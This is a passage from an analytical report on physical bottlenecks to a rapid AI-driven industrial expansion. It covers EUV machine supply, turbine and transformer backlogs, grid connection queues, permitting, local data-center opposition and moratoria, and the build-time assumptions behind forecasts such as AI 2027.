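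However, ASML's planned expansion falls well short of the engineer's test. Going from 65 machines to 110 in two years would be an increase of about 70 percent, while the test requires a threefold increase. If ASML reaches 110 in 2028, that will show that strong enough demand for chips can raise EUV output considerably, even before robots or AGI take over any of the work.

### Replacing EUV

A new way to print chips would avoid ASML's supply chain but would need its own. China's attempt to build its own EUV machine suggests how long it can take to set up a new supply chain. Köhler (2026), in *Ist die Stellung von Zeiss auf dem Weltmarkt durch China gefährdet?*, describes a prototype in Shenzhen that produces EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. Former ASML employees apparently work on it, and the team has used parts from older machines. The official target is usable chips by 2028,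 though people familiar with the project told Reuters that 2030 is more realistic. Competitive mass production would take considerably longer.

The team already knows that EUV works and roughly how to build the machine. It struggles to make parts precise enough, which takes a lot of physical trial and error. AGI could design experiments and interpret the results, but it would have to wait just as long for mirrors and test wafers.

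Other companies want to print chips with a different kind of light. One is the startup Substrate, whose head, James Proud, discussed using X-rays in an October 2025 interview with Stratechery. An X-ray machine could remove the bottleneck if it were much easier to manufacture than an EUV machine. But a new printing method would also mean a new process, so the first fabs to use it would probably need a full yield ramp.

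### Would scarce chips slow the whole economy?

Binder told a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, even if robots and computing turn out to be expensive. He added that the industry can make up for long lead times by running more projects at once.

The reader who had raised the problem still thought that doubling leading-edge production every year with current technology could be difficult, although chips probably wouldn't prevent a fast industrial explosion. They replied that whether Binder was right depends on whether much higher spending can rapidly expand a very complex industry with long lead times. They also suggested that the shortage might appear only after several doublings.

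An input can delay a project even if it makes up a small share of the cost. Dylan Patel estimates that the EUV machines needed for a gigawatt of AI chips cost about $1.2 billion, while the data center costs about $50 billion. The machines' cost is equivalent to 2.4 percent of the data center's, but without them the developer would have no chips to put in the building. Buyers can therefore afford to pay much more for the machines, but that doesn't mean ASML can make them sooner.

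Binder's point about starting more projects is right in principle, but builders would have to commit very early. If chip output is to double every year and a fab takes four years to build, the industry has to start 16 times as many fabs this year as it opens. With a two-year lead time, it would have to start only four times as many. Shorter lead times would make rapid growth much less risky, since companies wouldn't have to order so far ahead of demand.

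The supply of tools would have to grow just as fast. About 340 EUV machines should be in use at the end of 2026. To double that number in 2027, ASML would have to make 340 that year, four times as many as it plans. Fewer could be enough if each machine printed more wafers or each chip did more work, and AI could help with both.

Binder was describing an economy that has already shifted toward whatever it needs to grow quickly. By then, Zeiss and its suppliers would have had years to add furnaces, polishing machines and staff. The reader's objection applies more strongly to the first years after AGI, when industry would start with the equipment and specialists it has today.

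A chip shortage in those years would also affect the spread of AI more directly than it would affect the growth of factories. Steel mills could keep expanding with a limited number of AI workers, especially if people still did some of the work, but the number of AI systems that can run at once depends on the number of chips. According to Dylan Patel, when Google asked TSMC for more chips in 2025, TSMC said it could perhaps supply 5 to 10 percent more in 2026 and that larger increases would have to wait until 2027.

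## Turbines, transformers and grid connections: what the supply data show

Developers who get enough AI chips still need electricity to run them, and the equipment that generates and delivers it is scarce too. A factory can make a large transformer in about three months, but a buyer who orders one today may wait two or three years. Whether AI and robots could shorten that wait depends on what causes it.

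### How long buyers wait for equipment

*The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter article about a 2026 International Energy Agency (IEA) study of these shortages, gives delivery times of two to three years for transformers and five years for gas turbines. Saville (2026), in *The Universal Bottleneck*, gives similar figures for transformers (128 to 160 weeks) but puts the backlog for gas turbines at seven years. By either estimate, the wait for a large turbine is at least as long as most gas plants take to build.

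GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi make most large gas turbines. In 2025 they expected to sell about 100 gigawatts of turbines over five years for about $100 billion, according to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*. That is about 20 gigawatts a year for all uses and countries.

Turbine orders rose by 70 percent in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. If orders had previously matched production, and production stayed the same, the backlog would grow by 0.7 years of output every year, so each buyer would wait about eight months longer than someone who ordered a year earlier.

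The shortage also affects smaller equipment. In 2025 the IEA reported pressure on suppliers of both low-voltage and high-voltage equipment. A data center needs both kinds, and one late item, such as switchgear, can keep a finished building from opening.

### Waiting for the grid

A new power plant or data center also needs a grid connection. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* puts the wait for a large new power source in the United States at more than five years. In the central United States, MISO's studies and agreements alone take three to four years, and the developer may then have to wait for new lines or substations.

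More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including power plants, batteries and large users such as data centers, are stalled in grid connection queues worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that planned data centers far exceed what the grid can now support in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland.

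Not all of these projects reflect real demand. Data center developers often ask for a larger connection than they need at first, because they fill the buildings with computers gradually. Some also apply in several places and build in only one. Grid operators could therefore shorten the queue somewhat, without building anything, by charging for unused capacity or removing inactive projects.

### What the IEA expects to limit data centers

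In its annual *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, the IEA expects data centers' electricity use to about double by 2030, to about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year, if governments keep to their stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The IEA says delays in grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory chips and chip packaging are limiting growth. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the IEA counts 93 large AI data centers with a planned capacity of about 50 gigawatts.

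Fifty gigawatts equals two and a half years of the three turbine makers' expected sales. Many of the sites will use existing power plants or other sources, so they won't need that many new turbines, but other buyers want turbines too.

The forecast implies that growth will slow slightly. Data centers used 17 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and going from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 1,000 in 2030 requires growth of about 16 percent a year. The slowdown is much sharper for AI data centers. Their electricity use rose by 50 percent in 2025, but the IEA expected in its earlier 2026 report that it would triple by 2030, which requires growth of only about 25 percent a year.

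The largest technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expected them to spend 75 percent more in 2026. Despite this spending, the IEA kept its forecast for 2030 close to the one it had made a year earlier, because it thought bottlenecks had made faster growth less likely. It saw more room for growth after 2030, once suppliers had expanded.

The IEA based this forecast on today's suppliers and policies, so it doesn't account for what much more capable AI could change. But it suggests that suppliers need several years to respond, even when their customers are among the world's richest companies.

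### Does the wait count as build time?

Binder leaves suppliers' backlogs out of his growth model because they reflect how many orders are ahead of a buyer, not how quickly industry can make the product. For a power transformer, he counts only the three months it spends in the factory.

This is reasonable for a model of long-run growth. A construction lag slows growth because it ties up steel, copper and labor in something that doesn't produce anything yet, but a transformer that nobody has started to make ties up none of these. The number of transformers the world installs each year depends on what the factories produce, and a longer queue doesn't reduce it. If half the buyers canceled their orders, the others would get theirs sooner, but the factories wouldn't make any more.

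Saville asks instead how soon companies can build the infrastructure they are planning now. Someone who decides today to build a power plant has to wait for every earlier order to be filled. He thinks investors expect shortages to last 12 to 18 months, but that physical limits will make them last three to seven years.

The wait matters for the spread of AI mainly in the first years after a new capability appears. If developers suddenly want twice as many data centers, a queue of several years will delay most of the extra ones. AI companies could outbid other buyers for earlier places in the queue, since they lose so much money when their chips sit idle. That would speed up AI data centers but delay other projects, such as replacing old transformers in a city's grid.

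Faster manufacturing can also shorten the wait before manufacturing starts. Suppose a factory has room to work on 25 transformers at a time and each takes three months, so it makes 100 a year. If robots worked through the night and cut the time to six weeks, the same factory could make 200 a year. Each transformer would take only six weeks less to build, but the queue would move twice as fast. This works only if factory space is the limit. If the factory can't get enough steel for more than 100 transformers a year, it will still make only 100 with the robots.

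### How long a queue takes to shrink

Suppose a supplier makes 100 transformers a year and has orders for 400, so a new buyer has to wait four years. If the supplier immediately doubled its output, the wait would fall to two years.

The supplier has to build a factory and train people before it can double its capacity. If that takes three years, the old factory will make 300 of the 400 transformers on order in the meantime, and the larger operation will make the last 100 in six months. Doubling capacity therefore shortens the wait for someone who orders today by only six months, from four years to three and a half.

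Buyers who order later may benefit more, depending on how many others have ordered by then. The table shows waits in years for two buyers, one who orders today and one who orders on the day output doubles. The last column assumes orders have risen 70 percent, as turbine orders did in 2025.

| Time until output doubles | Ordering today | Ordering when output doubles, 100 new orders a year | Ordering when output doubles, 170 new orders a year |
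|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 year | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 2 years | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 3 years | 3.5 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 4 years | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.4 |

With 100 new orders a year, the larger operation would clear the backlog in another four years. With 170, the backlog would shrink by only 30 transformers a year, and long waits would last for more than a decade unless the supplier expanded again.

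How quickly suppliers could double their output is uncertain. Saville estimates that even an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, with 125,000 workers and no regulatory obstacles, would take three to four years to relieve the transformer shortage and four to five years to relieve the turbine shortage. According to the table, an expansion that takes four years would not shorten the wait for a buyer at the back of a four-year queue.

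His estimates may be too pessimistic. In the same article, he put ASML's output at 48 EUV machines a year and said that doubling it would take five to seven years. ASML is studying plans to more than double that output by 2028. But it would use its existing clean rooms, and a turbine maker whose factories are full may not be able to expand as quickly.

In a fast industrial explosion, suppliers would keep doubling their output. A supplier that made 100 units in the first year, 200 in the second and 400 in the third would fill the 400 orders in two years and three months. The queue would matter less with each doubling, but the first doublings determine how soon AI could spread.

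### Castings

The blades in the hottest part of a large gas turbine have to withstand enormous forces in gas hot enough to melt ordinary metal. Manufacturers cast each blade as a single crystal of a nickel alloy, because the boundaries between crystals are weak points. The metal has to solidify slowly. Saville says this takes 48 to 72 hours and concludes that nobody can speed it up.

As with Zeiss's mirrors, that limits how soon one blade is ready but not how many a company can make in a year, because the company can buy more furnaces. Saville's better argument is that new foundries need two to three years to reduce the share of blades they must reject.

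This resembles the yield ramp in a fab, and AI could help in the same way, by finding the causes of defects in fewer trials. Robots could build the foundry faster, but that would shorten only part of the delay. Suppose a foundry takes two years to build and another two and a half to reach good yields. Even if robots built it instantly, it would still need two and a half years to double the supply of blades. In the example above, someone ordering today would then wait three years and three months instead of four years.

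### Electrical steel and copper

The core of a transformer is made of grain-oriented electrical steel, whose crystals point in nearly the same direction so that it wastes less energy as the magnetic field changes. Mills produce this structure by heating the steel in controlled stages. Saville estimates that new production takes about five years to bring online, and says the chemistry of the heating step sets a minimum time.

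Mills can add furnaces too, so most of the five years must go into planning, building and adjusting the mill. Robots could shorten the construction, and AI could help engineers find the right settings. But a steel company must first be willing to pay for a plant that will need customers for decades, so long-term contracts may help more than robots or AI.

Saville also warns of a copper shortage of 304,000 tonnes. That is only about 1 percent of what the world refines in a year, and manufacturers can use aluminum for much of their wiring. He expects mine expansions to take four to six years and new mines 10 to 15, so copper could become a bigger problem if demand keeps growing quickly.

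### Machine tools and skilled workers

Suppliers need machine tools to cut turbine parts, and machinists to set up the tools. Saville reports that the United States has 354,800 machinists, 30 percent of them over 55. Transformer factories also need people to wind the coils, which in large transformers is still mostly skilled manual work. Saville estimates that training would take three to five years to bring even basic relief, because people learn to work precisely only through practice.

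AI and robots could help more here than with steel or castings. AI software, such as the kind Saville's company sells, can already write some of the instructions for machine tools. AI could also guide new workers, as it might on a building site.

If one robot learned to wind coils, its developer could copy the skill to every other robot, and the training time Saville describes would no longer apply. But winding may be hard for robots because the conductors and insulation are flexible, and Binder expects flexible materials to be among the hardest things for robots to handle. A robot would also have to be reliable, because a fault in the insulation could destroy a transformer years later.

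The supply of machine tools would probably grow faster, since machinery output doubles within months in Binder's transition model.

### Fear of another bust

Suppliers could have started expanding sooner, but many didn't, partly because they remember the early 2000s. Electricity demand seemed about to surge then, so GE, Siemens and others greatly increased their capacity to make gas turbines. Demand then collapsed, and according to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, the losses almost bankrupted some of them.

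A new factory normally pays for itself over 10 to 30 years. Suppose one costs $1 billion and makes $1 billion worth of turbines a year. If the company expects to use the factory for 20 years, it has to recover $50 million a year, or 5 percent of sales. If it expects the boom to last only four years, it has to recover $250 million a year, or 25 percent.

Data center developers could easily afford to pay 20 percent more for turbines. Power generation makes up about 7 percent of a data center's cost, so the increase would raise the total by at most 1.4 percent. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* calculates that paying twice the normal price for 100 gigawatts of turbines would give the three manufacturers an extra $100 billion. At their current rate, they would take 20 years to spend that much on all their factories and equipment.

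Buyers could therefore persuade suppliers to expand despite doubts about future demand, by paying in advance or promising to cover the cost of a factory if orders dried up. Highly capable AI might also convince suppliers that demand would last. But suppliers have reason to be careful, because the money for data centers increasingly comes from capital markets, and the IEA warns that investors' expectations could change how fast the industry grows. Some orders may also be duplicates, placed by buyers who hope to get a turbine from whichever manufacturer delivers first.

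These guarantees would work best if buyers offered them before the shortage became severe. A guarantee made after AGI arrives can still lead a company to build a foundry, but construction would start years later than it might have.

### Generating power on site

Many developers now plan to avoid the wait for a grid connection by building their own gas plants. *The IEA Weighs in* puts proposed on-site capacity at 70 gigawatts, almost all of it in the United States, but only 5.6 gigawatts are under construction. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts to be powering data centers by 2030.

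A site without a grid connection has to provide its own backup for turbines that fail or need maintenance, while power plants on a grid can share backup. The IEA calculates that a data center relying on its own gas plant needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than it uses, so a one-gigawatt site would need 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of turbines or engines.

A developer in a hurry can tolerate the extra cost. If a one-gigawatt data center costs about $50 billion, as Dylan Patel estimates, the 7 percent spent on power comes to $3.5 billion. The backup would add $1 billion to $2.5 billion. If the chips lose value as quickly as in the Colossus example, each month of delay would cost nearly $1 billion, so opening one to three months sooner would cover the cost of the backup.

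But if every developer did this, the same number of data centers would need more turbines, and the turbine queue would get longer. This is one reason the IEA doubts that on-site power is a faster route for data centers in general.

Small turbines and piston engines come from different production lines than large turbines, so developers can often get them sooner, but they burn more fuel for the same electricity. A small turbine on its own typically turns 30 to 40 percent of the energy in gas into electricity, compared with about 60 percent for the best large plants, which use the exhaust heat to drive a second turbine. The small turbine therefore needs one and a half to two times as much gas.

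People living near gas turbines breathe the exhaust, which led to the lawsuit over xAI's turbines in Mississippi. The IEA forecasts that gas will supply about 60 percent of the electricity for US data centers in 2030. It expects carbon dioxide emissions from data centers worldwide to rise by 70 percent by then (Kitson, 2026).

Solar power avoids both the turbine queue and the exhaust, but takes much more land and equipment. China's Talatan solar park, the largest in the world, has 15 gigawatts of panels and produces an average of 3 gigawatts. US factories make about 20 gigawatts of panels a year, enough for only three to five one-gigawatt data centers if each needs four to seven gigawatts of panels. China makes about 1,000 gigawatts a year, enough for 140 to 250, so the supply available to American developers depends heavily on trade policy.

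### Getting more from the existing grid

Grids have to be large enough for the few hours a year when demand peaks, so most lines have spare capacity the rest of the time. A data center that used less power during peak hours could connect without waiting for new lines and power plants. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* cites a Duke University study that found the US grid could supply 76 gigawatts more if data centers cut their use for 0.25 percent of the time, or about 22 hours a year.

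Leaving the chips in a one-gigawatt data center idle for 22 hours a year would waste $25 million to $30 million of their value, far less than waiting would cost. The developer could instead keep the computers running on batteries or generators during those hours.

Many AI data centers need batteries anyway, because their power use can swing by more than half of their capacity within a second, faster than a gas turbine can adjust. The IEA expects data centers to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030.

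The IEA estimates that flexible connections and better use of existing lines could make room for up to 1,600 of the 2,500 gigawatts in connection queues worldwide. For example, sensors can show when wind is cooling a power line, so the operator can safely send more electricity through it. AI can help forecast these conditions and control the flows. This may be the quickest way for AI to ease the shortage, since it needs few new machines. However, energy companies in an IEA survey named a lack of digital skills as the largest obstacle to using AI.

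Flexible demand wouldn't remove the limit for long. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* estimates that in its fastest scenarios, AI companies would use up the 76 gigawatts between 2026 and 2028. The data centers would still need their own transformers.

Developers can also find spare capacity by building smaller data centers. A local grid may have 100 megawatts to spare but almost never has a gigawatt. Splitting a large project among ten towns works well for running finished models, but it makes training a single model across all the computers harder. Former aluminum plants and steel mills offer larger connections, but other developers may already have taken the best sites.

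## Permits and local opposition: what the legal record shows

A developer that has secured chips, equipment and a site still needs permission to build. AI could speed up the paperwork, which takes some of the time needed to get permission. But authorities can also refuse, and in 2025 and 2026 US states, counties and towns blocked or paused many data centers.

### Which approvals each facility needs

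In addition to a grid connection, each type of facility needs its own set of US approvals:

| Facility | Main approvals |
|---|---|
| Chip fab | Air permit, permits for water and hazardous waste, local zoning and building permits |
| Gas power plant | Air permit, local zoning, in many states approval from the utility regulator |
| Nuclear reactor | NRC license, which includes a federal environmental review |
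| Data center | Local zoning and building permits, air permit for on-site generators or turbines |

*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey 2021), a study of US chip factories, lists 11 kinds of federal environmental requirements that can apply to a building site, on subjects from dredging to endangered species. Local rules apply too. GlobalFoundries' fab in Malta, New York, started late partly because two town boards first had to change their zoning.

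NEPA, the environmental review law, applies only if a federal agency funds or approves the project. A reactor always needs a review because it needs a federal license, while a privately funded data center on private land often doesn't.

*Implementing CHIPS*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes three levels of environmental review. Agencies exempt routine types of project, which made up 90 percent of proposals according to a 2012 Department of Transportation guide. Fabs didn't qualify for this exemption. For other projects, the agency writes an environmental assessment, an overview of the likely effects. The agency has to prepare a full environmental impact statement, with a public review, only if it finds that those effects would be significant.

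### How long approvals take

The 1,276 full environmental impact statements in federal data from 2010 to 2018 took an average of 4.5 years. VerWey and Epoch AI both cite this figure when discussing new fabs, but it covers only the projects with the largest expected environmental effects, so it is a poor guide to review times for a typical fab. Epoch AI expected reviews to cause less delay in the current political climate, and noted that companies can start on permits before they have funding. A 2023 law sets a deadline of two years for full statements and one year for environmental assessments.

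Because TSMC's Arizona site received a federal subsidy, it needed an environmental assessment, though not a full environmental impact statement. NIST published the draft in 2024, three years after construction began, so the review didn't delay the start of work.

Air permits are more likely to be on the critical path, because a company generally can't start building a major source of pollution without one. VerWey cites a 2017 White House report that found these permits could take 12 to 18 months for some large projects. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later set itself a goal of six months. If construction of a fab had to wait 15 months for a permit, meeting that goal would save nine months. That is more than the three to six months that the Samsung engineer expects AGI to save through better construction planning.

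Manufacturers seem to agree that NEPA isn't their main problem. When the Department of Commerce asked them in 2017 which rules were the greatest barriers, they most often named part of the Clean Water Act, followed by two parts of the Clean Air Act. NEPA wasn't in the top ten, according to an article in American Affairs.

A fab may also need new permits when it changes its equipment. Intel avoided this at its fab in Aloha, Oregon, with a flexible air permit that capped total emissions. The company could then make 150 to 200 changes without asking regulators each time, which VerWey says saved hundreds of business days. Such permits would become more valuable if AI helped engineers improve their processes more often, because each improvement might otherwise have to wait for approval.

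### Faster and slower countries

VerWey compared 635 new fabs built worldwide between 1990 and 2020. From the start of construction to the start of production, they took an average of 584 days in Japan, 620 in South Korea and 736 in the Americas, where most of the fabs were in the United States. Only Southeast Asia was slower, at 781 days.

These figures leave out permits obtained before construction, so they can't show directly that American permits are slow. VerWey thinks permits are part of the explanation, but the history suggests that other causes matter too. US fabs took an average of 665 days to build in the 1990s and 918 in the 2010s, though NEPA and the Clean Air Act date from around 1970 and applied in both decades.

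Lack of practice may be another cause. The number of new US fabs fell from 55 in the 1990s to 22 in the 2010s. In China it rose from 14 to 95, and the average build time fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s. Fabs also became larger and more complex over this period, which makes the effect of regulation harder to isolate.

Governments can do much of the preparation before a company arrives. Singapore offers industrial estates that already have power and roads, and some ready-made buildings with chilled water and gas supplies. Southeast Asia builds slowly on average, but that average includes other countries and leaves out time saved before construction, so it doesn't prove that this approach fails.

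### Reforms since 2024

In October 2024 President Biden signed a law exempting fabs subsidized under the CHIPS Act from NEPA review, as MacGillivray describes in *When Green and Growth Compete*. The law came too late to speed up TSMC's first Arizona building, which reached volume production that same quarter. Exempt fabs still need federal air and water permits, as Alex Herrgott, a former head of the federal permitting council, pointed out in Bloomberg Law's *Biden Chip Money Sparks Debate Over Plants' Environmental Impact*.

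Later reforms go further. In May 2025, in a case about a Utah railway, the Supreme Court ruled that judges should largely defer to agencies on how much an environmental review must cover. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centers and the power equipment that serves them. That December, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would give opponents 150 days to sue over a federal permit, instead of up to six years.

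It is too early to measure how these changes have affected full environmental reviews, because a review that began in July 2025 could run until July 2027 and still meet its two-year deadline.

The potential savings are largest for nuclear power. If licensing a reactor took six years, about as long as the NRC's review of NuScale's design, and construction took ten, as at Vogtle, the project would take 16 years. Finishing the license within the new 18-month limit would cut that to 11.5 years. But the deadline only requires the regulator to decide, so a developer with an incomplete application may be refused.

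For most data centers, these federal reforms matter less, because the main obstacles are in state and local government.

### How many data centers opponents have stopped

Several organizations count the US data centers affected by local opposition. The best known is Data Center Watch, a project of the AI company 10a Labs.

| Source | Period | What it counted | Projects | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
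| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | 2025 | Canceled | 25 | 4.7 gigawatts |
| Relae | July–September 2025 | Stopped | 7 | – |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | Stopped | 16 | – |

The Data Center Watch figures come from Fortune (2026), Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Heatmap Pro's count appears in Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reported the count by Relae, a climate company. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) put the planned investment halted that quarter at $64 billion.

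All three organizations found more disrupted projects in 2025 or 2026 than in the comparable earlier period, so the increase is probably real. But their totals can't be compared directly. Unlike a canceled project, a delayed one may still open at its original site.

Data Center Watch's method has limits too. Exponent (2025), an engineering consultancy, noted that Data Center Watch's first report relied on language models as well as human analysts. In many of the cases, permitting or a change in regulation caused the delay, and opponents may have had little to do with it. For some "blocked" projects, the company had withdrawn one proposal and submitted a similar one nearby. Data Center Watch also sells detailed versions of its reports to readers worried about local opposition.

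The effect on total capacity is harder to judge. Heatmap Pro's 4.7 gigawatts of canceled projects equal about 1 percent of the power that developers were requesting in Texas alone by August 2026, though developers will never build most of the Texas projects. If developers propose 200 data centers but there are only enough turbines and transformers for 50, opponents could block 100 without reducing the number that open, because the equipment would go to the others. But if AI and robots made equipment plentiful, every refusal would mean one fewer data center.

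Opposition has also spread to every state except Hawaii, according to a June article in Fortune (2026). The number of opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later, then leveled off, reaching 843 by the second quarter. Residents object to the demand for electricity, water and land, and many fear they will pay for new power lines through their utility bills. On-site gas plants can provoke more opposition.

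Residents don't always win. In Saline, Michigan, they voted against a $16 billion data center, and construction began weeks later anyway.

### Moratoria

A moratorium stops approvals for a whole area, so a developer can't avoid it by improving an application. In July 2026 New York became the first state to impose one, blocking new large data centers for up to a year, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). The legislature had already passed a bill for a one-year moratorium, but Governor Kathy Hochul imposed the pause on her own, as Hughes (2026) reported in *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*. The moratorium halted $10 billion of development, according to the headline of Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026).

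Three weeks later, Texas paused approvals too. Texas has the second-most data centers of any state and was on course to overtake Virginia. Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers applying to connect to the state's main grid, according to Cobler (2026), in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*. Requests from more than 1,800 projects totaled over 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand. Developers would have to disclose their tax breaks, their power and water use, and the facility's owners. Abbott said the audit was needed because some data centers had failed to answer an earlier survey.

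Within two weeks, regulators had narrowed the audit to at most 300 projects, according to Cobler (2026), in *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*. The grid operator, ERCOT, expected to finish by December, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. By mid-November, the state's environmental regulators were already reviewing data center permits again, according to Rains (2026), in *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

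Even a short pause can affect many projects. The pause in Texas led ERCOT to delay its first group review of large power users (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the Texas audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of data centers and cost developers up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). That is about $300 million per gigawatt, or less than 1 percent of the cost of a one-gigawatt data center. The audit could also help serious developers if it removes speculative requests from the queue.

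Some local governments now pause data center development before anyone has proposed a project. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists an 18-month pause in Santa Fe County, New Mexico, and one that lasts through 2031 in Independence County, Arkansas, where officials worry about the water supply. Seventeen ballot measures on data centers also advanced during the 2026 elections.

### Which of these delays AI could shorten

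Delays are easiest to reduce when they happen because officials have too much work. In 2022 local officials were using a makeshift trailer as an office to process all the permits for the GlobalFoundries fab, according to CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*. AI could help the same officials handle more permits. A state could also hire more officials, which wouldn't require new technology.

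| Cause of delay | What AI could do | What would need a change in law or a political decision |
|---|---|---|
| Too few officials | Check applications and draft replies | Letting officials rely on AI |
| Missing information | Find gaps before the developer applies | – |
| Public consultation | Prepare documents and sort comments | Shortening the consultation |
| Lawsuits | Find errors that opponents could challenge | Limiting who can sue, or when |
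| Refusals and moratoria | Find another site or a less disruptive design | Granting permission |

Suppose a permit takes 15 months: nine for preparing and reviewing documents, two for public comments and four for an appeal. If AI did the document work instantly, the permit would still take six months. If the county then imposed a one-year moratorium, the developer would wait 18 months.

AI could also make opposition more effective. Residents could use it to find weaknesses in an environmental study or prepare a lawsuit they couldn't otherwise afford. Officials would then have more objections to answer, though they could also use AI to help answer them.

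Developers may be able to avoid some refusals. AI could help them design quieter buildings or find sites where cooling wouldn't strain the water supply. They could also offer residents more money. A payment of $100 million would be large for a small town but only 0.2 percent of the cost of a $50 billion data center. These measures could work where people object mainly to how a project would affect them, but less well where they oppose AI itself.

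### Would competition break the limits?

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder doubts that regulation could stop automated industry everywhere, because governments would compete for it. He argues that if one US state banned the robots, companies would build in a neighboring state, and if the United States gave them up, China could gain a much larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from acquiring the technology, and he expects the profits to be so large that at least one would accept it.

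Some of the evidence supports him. Intel representatives said that without Oregon's flexible permit, the company would probably have moved production to other states or to its fabs in Ireland or Israel. GlobalFoundries expanded in Singapore instead of New York. xAI put turbines for its Memphis data centers in Mississippi, where the rules were looser. Texas began reviewing permits again within about three and a half months.

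But restrictions have also spread from one place to the next. Superior, Wisconsin, imposed a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a moratorium after developers approached nearby towns. On Binder's argument, these places would have competed for the projects. Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoria in early 2026, with support from both parties. DCD reported in September that even Loudoun County, Virginia, which had been among the places most welcoming to data centers and has more of them than anywhere else in the world, had voted to pause new applications.

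Most of these restrictions are temporary so far, and many places still allow data centers. This fits Binder's claim that regulation can delay growth more easily than stop it. But the record is only a partial test of that claim, because today's data centers create few permanent jobs for nearby residents. An automated industry that could make a whole state rich would be harder to turn down, but it might also put many more people out of work, which could strengthen opposition.

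Moving a project to a more permissive place also takes time. Suppose a developer has spent a year on studies and permits when the county announces a one-year moratorium. The developer can wait it out or repeat the studies and permitting elsewhere, which may also take about a year. Either choice delays the data center's opening.

Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, discusses whether authoritarian governments would have an advantage in an industrial explosion, so that one could lose the race to AGI but win the race to build industry. Such governments can overrule local opponents more easily. But democracies can build quickly too. Over the three decades in VerWey's data, Japan and South Korea, both democracies, built fabs faster on average than China did.

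A small country that allowed robots would also have to import most of its first machines, whereas Binder's growth rates are for an economy that makes everything it needs, from steel to chips. The countries that make the machines could refuse to sell them. Even China, with its huge industrial base and a government determined to expand chipmaking, can't buy EUV machines because the Netherlands doesn't let ASML export them there. China's own version is still years from mass production.

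In the first years after AGI, the argument that competition will overcome local opposition is much stronger for data centers than for their suppliers. Hundreds of places could host a data center, but if local authorities refused to let ASML or Zeiss expand, no other town could quickly take over the work. Over a decade or more, a large country could probably build replacements for what it can't import.

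## Forecasts and scenarios: what they assume about build times

Several well-known forecasts of AI's effects depend on how fast people or robots can build things. They range from a robot workforce that doubles within months to changes that take decades. They disagree partly because of what each leaves out. Few estimate the delays from permits, specialized tools or raw materials.

### Turning car factories into robot factories

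Carl Shulman, a researcher who advised the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued for very fast growth in a 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. His scenario starts when AI already does research better than people. Manufacturers made only hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, but more than 60 million cars. If the car industry switched to robots and produced the same total weight, it could make about a billion human-sized robots a year, assuming 1.5 tonnes per car and 90 kilograms per robot. Until there were enough robots, AI would direct people through phones and headsets. Shulman expected robots to do more physical work than people in less than a year, and their number to double within months after that.

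He based the doubling time on costs. A $50,000 robot that did a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of work a year would pay for itself in months. Like Davidson and Hadshar later, he allowed for each robot's share of the factory's cost to rise roughly tenfold if industry doubled every year. He expected mass production and AI labor to cut costs enough to offset this.

This calculation treats a delay as an expense. A company may be able to afford a factory that has to pay for itself in a year, but it can't make robots there until the factory is built and equipped. Shulman acknowledged a similar gap in another estimate, that AI direction might raise the output of workers around the world five- to tenfold on a "naive view" that ignores the time needed to make new tools for them.

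In one version of AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, AI surpasses people at every cognitive task in December 2027. In 2028, the United States and China create special economic zones, where they waive bureaucratic rules and an AI system plans production. Workers follow the instructions it sends to their phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, the factories make a million robots a month. AI 2027 estimates that this robot economy would double in size in about a year if it had to make everything itself, and faster while it could trade with the rest of the economy.

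They support the estimate partly by calculating that a car factory today produces roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. But the presses, welding machines and building needed for another factory come from other industries. Binder's input-output model includes those industries and still gives a doubling time of about a year, so the estimate may be right even though the comparison is weak.

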